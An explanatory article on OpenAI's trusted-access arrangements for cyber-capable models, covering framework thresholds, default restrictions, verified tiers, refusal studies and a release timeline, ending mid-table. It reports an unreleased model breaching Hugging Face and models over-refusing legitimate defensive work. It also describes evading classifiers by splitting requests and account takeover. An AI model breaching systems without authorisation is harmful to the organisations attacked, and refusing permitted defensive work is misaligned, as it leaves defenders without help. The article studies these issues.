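# Trusted access as a condition for releasing AI models with high cyber capability

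## What is trusted access, and what triggers it?

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI developer applies two sets of rules to the use of a model for cybersecurity work. Ordinary users face strict limits, called the default restrictions. People and organisations that prove their identity and defensive purpose get verified access, which lifts some of those limits. OpenAI started such a programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it "an identity and trust-based framework" for putting cyber skills in the right hands. Anthropic runs comparable programmes.

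Developers adopted trusted access because their newer models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, work that used to take skilled specialists. OpenAI uses a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, to judge whether a model has enough of that ability to be dangerous. Most of what "trusted access" means in practice depends on what that policy requires and what it leaves unspecified.

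### Flaws, exploits and dual-use requests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do things its makers never meant it to do, such as hand over private data or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a repair, called a patch, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue so that everyone who runs the software knows to update. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers prize zero-days because no patch exists and defenders have little to look out for. Known flaws stay useful to attackers too, because many organisations install patches late.

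A proof of concept is a small exploit written to show that a flaw is real. Security staff write them to learn whether a newly announced flaw affects their own systems, how urgent the repair is and whether the patch has worked. An attacker can use the same code against somebody else's systems.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". Finding a flaw means reading code and working out where its assumptions fail, whether the person plans to repair the program or break into it. Defenders also use attacks for testing, since a good way to check a patch is to attack the patched system and see whether the attack fails.

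A dual-use request is one that serves defence or attack equally well. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which an engineer might type before repairing her company's product and a criminal might type about someone else's code. Requests at the extremes are easier because a model can respond the same way to everyone, by refusing to steal passwords or explaining how to install a patch. For the many requests in between, refusing hinders defenders and answering helps attackers, and reading the request more closely often doesn't reveal which of the two is asking. Information about the person might, and trusted access is an attempt to use that information.

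### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of a document first published in December 2023, covers three areas in which a model might contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, OpenAI defines two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly strengthens existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

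Each cybersecurity definition has two criteria, and a model qualifies by meeting either one. OpenAI worded the definition of High differently in its December 2025 post on cyber resilience.

| Level | One way to qualify | The other way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| High, framework text (April 2025) | Automates whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
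| High, OpenAI's later gloss (December 2025) | Develops working zero-day exploits that succeed remotely against well-defended systems | Meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
| Critical, framework text (April 2025) | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems, with no human intervention | Devises and carries out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

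A hardened target is a system whose owners have added extra protections. The two wordings of High differ. The framework's definition starts with a general test, that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and gives the two kinds of automation as ways of doing so. It does not mention zero-days. The concern is that automation will increase the number of attacks of the kinds that already happen. The December wording is stricter in one way, since a remote zero-day against a well-defended system is hard to develop, and looser in another, since a model can qualify by helping a human intruder without automating anything.

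That easier side closes a gap raised in the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which called the High threshold vague and objected that AI might boost human hackers enormously well before it automated their work. A model that did so could arguably stay below High under the framework's wording, but not under the gloss. OpenAI offered the gloss as an explanation of High, so the April text remains the policy and the December text shows how the company reads it.

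The same critic thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but OpenAI announced in September 2026, less than a year and a half after publishing the definition, that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff set the model to work on a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened, without expert hints. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, though against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully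 hardened target. The definition leaves OpenAI to judge whether these results amount to "many" hardened critical systems. That is open to argument, and the company chose the more cautious reading.

### From a test result to an obligation

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. It treats the score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since better tools may draw out more later. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs the scores with other evidence and decides whether the model has reached a threshold. The group then reviews a second document on the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

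The obligation can arise without proof that a model is dangerous. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. This precaution brings models under the rules earlier than a strict reading of the definitions would.

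Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. The 2025 text gives examples of safeguards only for High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

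Astra came before OpenAI had finished rewriting its safety framework. In mid-August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. The headline refers to a breach that another unreleased OpenAI model had caused at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. The system card of 3 September still used the 2025 definition of Critical, and at the end of that month OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its newer training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

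OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before release, is the fullest public account of what the Critical level required for Astra. It names two dangers that safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model to attack hardened systems, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Verified access addresses only the first, because checking a customer's identity does not stop a model from attacking on its own initiative. For the second, OpenAI relies on training the model to stay within its instructions and on monitoring what it does.

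### Default restrictions and verified access

Astra's default restrictions work in layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it uses classifiers, separate automated systems that read the conversation, to look for what the training misses. A fast classifier passes conversations about cybersecurity or biology to a slower model, which identifies the kind of threat the answer would pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. OpenAI also uses the classifiers to withhold some dual-use help that the model's training would allow. For users without verified access, for example, it restricts vulnerability research that agents carry out at scale and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together.

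The last layer works at the account level. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can switch it to a version of the model that refuses most dual-use requests, prompt the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account.

Verified access relaxes the classifiers, so approved defenders meet fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware, take apart compiled programs or check patches. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists activities that remain blocked for verified users, including credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. Monitoring also continues. According to its cybersecurity action plan of April 2026, OpenAI grades access by trust, the needs of the user's mission and the defensive effect of the work. In August it renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue is now verified access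 to the general models, and Daybreak Red gives approved users access to specialised cyber models.

When OpenAI released Astra, it compared what the model would do under the default restrictions and under Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under the default restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. For finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, it reached 100%. On a separate set of advanced and unrestricted cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% under Daybreak Blue, which suggests that verified access permits only a limited range of additional requests. These are OpenAI's own tests of what its system permits, and they do not measure how well the company chooses whom to approve.

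### What "condition" means

People who call trusted access a condition may mean that OpenAI can release a model only with strict defaults, that users must pass verification to use the model's cyber skills, or that defenders will tolerate strict defaults only if verified access exists.

For release, the framework requires OpenAI to establish that every plausible known route to severe harm is covered by at least one of three claims, but lets the company choose the safeguards. The "robustness" claim is that users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make it drop its refusals. The "usage monitoring" claim is that OpenAI will catch or stop abusers before the harm grows too large. The "trust-based access" claim is that the people who get the model will not misuse it. The framework gives examples of safeguards for each claim,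 but OpenAI does not promise to use them in a given launch.

Strict defaults are therefore how OpenAI chose to meet its own written requirement. It had less choice than it seems, because a company that opens a model to the general public knows little about most of its users. It can hardly claim that all of them are trustworthy, so it has to rely on refusals and monitoring to show that it meets the requirement. OpenAI could avoid strict defaults by selling a High model only to vetted customers, but it said in December 2025 that it could not rely on any single kind of safeguard, including vetted access.

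It is much less clear how strict the defaults must be. The critic of the 2025 text wrote that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

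The framework does not require OpenAI to open a model's cyber skills to anyone, or to make verification a condition of using them. But once the company decides to open them, something like verification follows. The framework applies again whenever OpenAI changes how it offers a model so significantly that the earlier safeguards report is out of date, and lifting restrictions for a group of users looks like such a change. Because the model would refuse fewer of that group's requests, the argument that they will do no harm has to depend more on who they are.

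The framework calls for rather little evidence that trust-based access works. For robustness, it suggests expert attacks on the safeguards, public bounties for jailbreaks and standard tests. For trust-based access, it suggests only gradual release to wider groups with careful monitoring for abuse. It lists identity checks and rules that stop a banned user from opening new accounts among the possible safeguards, but suggests no test of whether they work.

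The case that verified access makes strict defaults tolerable is practical and has almost no basis in the framework. The closest support there is a guideline, attached to the High level, that OpenAI should contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, which a company could do without verifying any users. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend".

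Astra's launch suggests that OpenAI does not treat trusted access as a condition of release. The company offered the model broadly with strict defaults, let only a limited set of testers and organisations use it for advanced cyber work, and planned to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI's legal compliance document also suggests this. Its upper two cyber tiers largely repeat the High and Critical wording, and it bars deployment until risk falls to an acceptable level, but its section on safety mitigations does not mention trusted access.

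### One request at three levels

OpenAI published a worked example in May 2026, when it had three levels of access: its general model GPT-5.5 with default restrictions, the same model with verified access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version for a smaller group under stronger checks. The example begins with a request to write and document a proof of concept for a flaw in a web-development toolkit. The flaw was already public and had a patch.

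When a user asks for an exploit under the default restrictions, a classifier may flag the conversation and direct the user to the verified-access programme. If the classifier doesn't flag it, the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a user with verified access, the same model builds a deliberately vulnerable test program, writes an exploit for it and supplies the documentation.

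OpenAI describes this as the defensive task of checking that a repair has worked in an environment the user is authorised to test. The request mentions neither a repair nor authorisation. The user's verified status supplies that context, so a verified user gets a different answer to the same request.

The next request is to run the exploit against a live target, identified only by a web address. GPT-5.5 with verified access refuses, but offers to help the user find exposed systems within their own organisation and draft a safe way to check them. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts, builds a procedure for attacking the target and reports a successful trial run against a local test service.

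The text of the request contains no evidence that the user owns the target or has permission to attack it. At the top level, OpenAI relies on safeguards around the conversation: stronger verification, account controls, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. If any of these fails, for instance because someone has taken over an approved user's account, the request itself gives the model little indication of the problem.

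GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model, was barely more skilled than the general model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. In May 2026, moving up an access level therefore mostly gave users a more permissive model. That began to change in August, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red and also trained it to be more capable.

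## Why pair strict defaults with verified access?

Giving two people different answers to the same request needs a justification, and OpenAI has developed one in a series of documents since December 2025. It amounts to an argument with five premises:

- A single request rarely shows whether the person behind it means to attack or defend.
- Blocking all dual-use work would do serious harm to defence.
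- The danger of an answer depends on who receives it as well as on what the model can do.
- No one kind of safeguard is enough.
- Similar capabilities will spread, so defenders should have them first.

If all five premises hold, a developer should limit what the public can do with a model, identify defenders and lift the limits for them early. Outside researchers have examined the premises about intent and the burden on defenders. The others rest mainly on OpenAI's judgement, and the prediction that capabilities will spread gives the policy only mixed support.

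### What a request can show about intent

OpenAI supports its premise about intent with one ambiguous example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) had made a more general version of the argument the year before. It pointed out that a safety system that reads only the conversation has to infer who is asking from what the user supplies, which an attacker can make up. An attacker can also split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones and collect the answers. Wybitul proposed refusing ambiguous requests by default and answering them for users who supply evidence that is hard to fake. An identity check costing less than $2 might be enough for moderately risky topics, and a professional certificate for riskier ones.

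In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied how models respond when the only evidence of good faith is the user's word. They analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students mentioned their authorisation, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements without changing the tasks, the refusal rate for these requests fell to 13.7%.

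The study suggests that models learn to be suspicious of people who say they are security researchers because attackers often pretend to be. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh such claims better. But they still can't check from inside the conversation whether a claim is true, whereas a developer can check it beforehand.

Researchers at Irregular, the laboratory that later tested Astra, also considered stated intent unreliable, but they proposed ignoring it (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). They wrote two requests that both asked a model to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, copy them and delete the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, yet three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

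Linder and colleagues propose that developers rate the technical substance of a request by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would replace, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They compare a request to make a script run whenever someone logs in to a Windows computer with a nearly identical request about a Cisco network device. Established catalogues of attack techniques put the two in the same category, but they rated the Cisco request as rarer, more dangerous and more dependent on expert knowledge.

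This approach weakens OpenAI's premise somewhat, since many requests that look ambiguous differ in how much they would help attackers and defenders. Other requests remain ambiguous, such as writing an exploit, which is the main technical work of an attack but also routine for a red team. The ratings do not depend on who is asking, so they cannot separate the two. Linder and colleagues concede that judging requests one at a time misses an attacker who splits an attack into small pieces. They also suggest combining their ratings with verification, so that a developer could allow riskier requests from users it knows more about.

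### What refusals cost defenders

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". The student competition offers an early measure of that impact. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, but 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for hardening, which means adding protections to a system. They refused no requests to analyse logs. Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals, so students got a little help in some of the refused cases.

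When an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face in July 2026, staff there tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

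Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an incident. Verified access also helps in an emergency only if approval comes beforehand or very fast. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, called on the US government to provide verified, logged access to full-strength cyber tools, with emergency enrolment during major incidents.

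When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it set a wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers block some probably harmless requests so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the company as calling the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic also expected to block red-teaming and exploit development until it could better limit access to "known good actors". It reasoned that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation.

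### Why the user counts, and why vetting is not enough

Anthropic's reasoning matches OpenAI's premise that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. OpenAI stated this premise most directly in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* in April 2026, when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions.

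This is hard to dispute as a statement about risk, but it is less clear that a developer can observe the relevant difference between users. An identity check confirms a user's name and reveals little about their purpose. An employer, a record of security work or a signed statement about authorised use reveals more, but only while the verified user controls the account. In its April action plan, OpenAI responded by setting more requirements as a model becomes more capable or permissive, including legal attestations, security commitments and abuse reporting.

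OpenAI argues against relying on vetting alone because cybersecurity "touches almost every field". Web developers and hospital administrators need some security help but don't think of themselves as defenders, so a programme for vetted professionals would leave most of them out. The general model has to stay useful to them, so it needs its own protections. These also have to change after launch, and in the action plan OpenAI reserved the right to tighten its blocks, cut usage quotas, make people prove their identity again, or move an account to a lower level of access.

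### If the capability will spread anyway

In February 2026 OpenAI predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as its reason for getting its own models to defenders first. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's April action plan, made the case more strongly. It argued that advanced cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, so democratic societies must use their temporary lead, while defenders have a capability that attackers lack, to build a lasting defensive advantage. By August, OpenAI was saying that the time defenders had to prepare was shrinking.

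The prediction explains OpenAI's hurry to enrol defenders, but whether it supports or undermines strict defaults depends on how soon attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. If that takes a year, restrictions give defenders a year to repair their software, but if it takes a week, they mostly inconvenience defenders who have not enrolled.

OpenAI wrote in the action plan that criminals do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm, because mid-range ones already help them. Limits on the best model therefore leave much of today's crime unaffected, but they can still hold back attacks that only the best model makes possible, such as those in the definition of Critical.

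### The simpler alternatives

A developer could avoid running two sets of rules by withholding the model, releasing it without limits, or applying the same filter to every user.

OpenAI's action plan argues against both unrestricted release and limiting access to "a small number of selected organizations". It names no competitor, but in the same month Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. OpenAI argued against such narrow access because attackers would not wait, and because national defence depends on many kinds of organisation, including local governments and small water utilities. It called its own approach "controlled acceleration". OpenAI sells access to its models, so wide distribution also suits its business.

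Policy researchers had already described the choice as a scale. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines differential access as shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Its authors distinguish three approaches:

| Approach | Who gets the capability | When it fits | Main drawback |
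|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Everyone, or as many defenders as possible | Modest capability, or open models already match it | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Users in tiers, according to trust and need | Medium and higher risk | Complicated to run, and may slow legitimate defenders |
| Deny by Default | A few selected defenders | The highest risk, such as giving a criminal group the powers of a state | Most defenders go without |

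The IAPS researchers object to withholding powerful models mainly because of what they call an "offensive overhang". If defenders lack the newest capability while a hostile state develops or steals it, they will be unprepared when someone uses it against them. The researchers would therefore give some defenders access to even the most dangerous models. They oppose unlimited release of powerful models because criminals would get the same access as defenders.

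A developer can place one model at two points on the access scale. Safeguards limit what a model will do, which can make it suitable for the public even when the unrestricted version is not. Strict defaults produce this limited version, and verified access is a form of Manage Access for the capabilities the defaults block.

The most serious alternative to pairing strict defaults with verified access is to filter everyone alike. This is simple to run and requires no personal documents, but the developer must pick one level of strictness for people who pose very different risks.

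### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 dual-use requests, of which 10,000 (1%) are malicious. Its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 9,500 malicious requests and 99,000 legitimate ones, and lets 500 malicious requests through. More than nine in ten of the blocked requests are legitimate, because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones.

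Now suppose the developer exempts verified users from the filter. They send 60% of the legitimate requests and 1% of the malicious ones. The filter handles the other 396,000 legitimate requests and wrongly blocks 39,600 of them. It misses 495 of the 9,900 malicious requests from unverified users. With the 100 from verified users, the number of malicious requests that get through rises from 500 to 595.

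The developer could also use a stricter filter, which catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 30% of the others.

| Arrangement | Malicious requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter for everyone | 500 | 99,000 |
| Ordinary filter, verified users exempt | 595 | 39,600 |
| Strict filter for everyone | 100 | 297,000 |
| Strict filter, verified users exempt | 199 | 118,800 |

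Strict defaults block fewer legitimate requests when verified users are exempt. If the filter applies to everyone, moving from the ordinary to the strict version blocks 495 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it stops. Exempting verified users lowers that number to 200, because most of the legitimate users whom the strict filter would block are verified.

The pairing still leaves unverified users worse off. Compared with an ordinary filter for everyone, the strict filter with exemptions stops 301 more malicious requests but wrongly blocks 19,800 more legitimate ones. That increase falls entirely on unverified users, who have 30% of their legitimate requests blocked instead of 10%. Total wrongful blocks would return to the ordinary filter's 99,000 if verified users sent two thirds of the legitimate requests instead of 60%.

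The result depends most heavily on the assumption that verified users send only 1% of the malicious requests. If the filter catches a share *c* of malicious requests and verified users send a share *v* of them, the share that gets through is (1 − *c*) + *cv*. Even a perfect filter would let through the share *v*. If *v* rises from 1% to 5%, the strict filter with exemptions lets through 595 malicious requests, more than the ordinary filter does without exemptions. The two filters let through the same number when *v* is about 4%. Strict defaults also give attackers more reason to obtain a verified account, so *v* may rise when the developer tightens the filter.

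The example also treats every request as equally important. Exempting verified users from the ordinary filter spares 59,400 legitimate requests and lets through 95 more malicious ones, a ratio of about 625 to one. The exemption is worthwhile unless the average extra malicious request does more than 625 times as much harm as a wrongful block, which it might. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of cyber harm, and that capable attackers account for much of the risk. These attackers are probably also the best at getting verified accounts. The ratio also depends on how common malicious requests are. If they made up 10% of the total instead of 1%, it would fall to about 57 to one.

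Finally, real programmes do not exempt verified users from everything. According to an Anthropic help page, verification can lift its blocks on high-risk dual-use work, but blocks on activities such as mass data theft and writing ransomware stay in place. Daybreak Blue allowed as little advanced work with GPT-5.6 Sol as it later did with Astra. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, Sol under Blue completed 2.0% of requests for work such as building exploit chains, while GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red completed 95.0%. For such work, the total exemption in the example resembles Red. Verified attackers and defenders in Blue would both gain much less than the example assumes.

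### Independent arguments for and against

Wybitul argued that verification can be a strict improvement. If a developer requires it only for requests the system would otherwise refuse, nobody loses help they already had, and legitimate users can apply for more. The developer can also make the checks demanding enough to deter most attackers. This holds for the move from the first row of the table to the second, except that a few attackers will pass the checks. It does not hold if the developer also tightens its defaults, because some people then need approval for help they used to get without it. Wybitul acknowledged this drawback and thought the right balance would differ between fields. He considered the balance favourable for research on dangerous pathogens, where governments already certify people and few ordinary users would notice the restriction.

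*Beyond Glasswing*, by two researchers associated with IAPS (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), argues that AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them. A developer has to test each patch for conflicts before issuing it, and the organisations that install it must test it again without interrupting their services. Faulty updates can cause disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. Limited access gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can find them.

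Ee and Kraprayoon do not think the time gained by restricting access is worth much by itself. They compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody uses the interval to make and distribute a vaccine. Hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to run an advanced model, even if a developer readily approves them. In their view, neither Anthropic's narrow programme nor OpenAI's broader one included a concrete plan for turning access into protection for such organisations. They want governments to choose the most exposed defenders, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to install them.

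This challenges OpenAI's assumption that getting a capability first makes defenders safer. OpenAI recognised part of the problem in its action plan, which proposed reaching small hospitals and water utilities through security firms and government-backed programmes. Other IAPS researchers doubt that developers can choose well on their own. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* includes the objection that companies design these programmes without a full view of the threats, some of which only governments with classified intelligence can see.

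Ee and Kraprayoon also describe drawbacks that would exist even if everything worked. Restricted release delays useful products and makes it hard for outsiders to check what a company claims about its model. It also creates a gap between organisations that have the best AI and those that do not. The 2025 IAPS report had warned that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and might invite legal action. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer of the security firm Aisle, raised the same concern about inequality in the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*

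Verification also reduces privacy because it ties a person's real identity to what they ask. Wybitul thought developers should publish clear privacy policies and use logging methods that protect users. In its April announcement, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, a setting under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. Security teams that handle stolen credentials or clients' secrets have good reason to want that setting, but developers have good reason to refuse it so they can watch for abuse. Hugging Face said one benefit of running a model itself was that none of the intruder's data left its own systems.

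One objection to selective access is that it gives AI companies power to help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes. OpenAI tried to answer this objection in its April announcement, which said that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria that the company could increasingly automate. Identity checks can meet such criteria, but OpenAI's levels of access also depend on mission and defensive effect, and its action plan favours companies that protect thousands or millions of others. Somebody at OpenAI has to judge those things, and that judgement matters more as the default restrictions become stricter.

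## How has OpenAI applied the condition from one release to the next?

OpenAI announced tiered access in December 2025, before it had treated any model as High in cybersecurity, and revised the arrangement with nearly every major release over the following year. It opened verified access to many more people while keeping the default restrictions strict. It also began to train its specialised models for skill as well as permissiveness. With Astra, it made even defenders it had already verified wait for access to the model's advanced cyber skills.

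| Date | Model | Evidence of capability | Default restrictions | What verified users received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Score on hacking exercises up from 27% to 76% in three months | Refusal of clear abuse, with monitoring | A promise of tiered access |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | First model OpenAI treated as High | Refusals and classifiers | Fewer blocks after an identity check |
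| April 2026 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | General model GPT-5.4 rated High | Same kinds of safeguard | Programme widened to thousands of people, with the new model for a vetted few |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Little more skilled than GPT-5.5 | Same kinds of safeguard | Preview for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, with new flaws found in widely used software | Stronger classifiers | Daybreak Blue for general models, Red for specialised ones |
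| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | First model rated Critical | Refusal of exploit writing, plus monitoring of the model's own conduct | Advanced use for a few testers, Blue to follow |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 tests in a demanding government exercise | Stricter again | GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak |

### Planning for High

OpenAI based its December announcement on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. Specialisation may account for part of the jump, since GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specialises in long programming tasks. The exercises also have known solutions, and nobody defends the system while the solver works. A high score therefore shows that a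 model has many of the skills an attack requires, but not that it could break into a well-defended company.

Because of this trend, OpenAI planned as though each new model might be High. It said it would soon offer tiered access to people working on cyberdefence, but it had not decided which capabilities to open to everyone and which to reserve. It could already respond to suspicious requests by blocking the answer, passing the request to a safer or less capable model, or escalating the case for enforcement, which combined automated and human review.

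The pilot began on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. By default the model refused clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and classifiers monitored for suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that these measures might affect developers and security staff while it was adjusting them. Individuals could verify their identity to be blocked less often, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Verified users still had to follow the company's usage policies, which banned stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

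*Path to Astra* dates the first model OpenAI treated as High to February, which points to GPT-5.3-Codex. "Treated as" is OpenAI's phrase, and it fits the precaution the company announced in December. The February announcement does not mention the label, though. In April, OpenAI mentioned the High rating straight after naming GPT-5.4, in a sentence about safeguards that also covered GPT-5.3-Codex, so a reader could take GPT-5.4 to be the first.

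### More people and more permissive models

On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Defenders need to do this kind of analysis to examine malware, which seldom comes with source code.

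SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) says individuals could get access by verifying themselves on a ChatGPT page, and companies by applying through their OpenAI representative. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who found OpenAI's announcement hard to follow, the individual check involved a photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed.

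"Verified" now covered several levels of access. Everyone who passed the first check got the existing models with fewer interruptions. GPT-5.4-Cyber went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers who had authenticated themselves further. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists early participants in the programme, including large banks, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so they could evaluate its cyber skills and safeguards.

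OpenAI's April announcement contains no benchmark scores. The company's main argument about capability was that it had seen people get stronger results from existing models by building better software around them and using more computing power on each task. It concluded that safeguards could not wait for "a single future threshold". This reasoning fits poorly with a policy organised around thresholds, but it explains why OpenAI kept changing its restrictions between thresholds.

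OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, then GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged that the specialised model added little capability, but hoped to learn from a small group what permissive models did in practice. It recommended that most security teams stay with GPT-5.5 under verified access.

With the May release, OpenAI also tightened the conditions for account holders. From 1 June, it required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that protects accounts against phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. The rule addresses the risk of someone taking over an approved account, a risk that grows as a model refuses fewer requests.

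### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and the share of requests answered

By August many defenders were still having requests refused. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red, for specialised ones. It recommended that most defenders start with Blue. The first new model in Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, for teams whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming.

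OpenAI built a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to show the difference between the tiers. It measures how often a model carries out requests for advanced work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, bypassing a login or gaining administrator powers from an ordinary account. OpenAI ran the same test on Astra in September.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
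|---|---|
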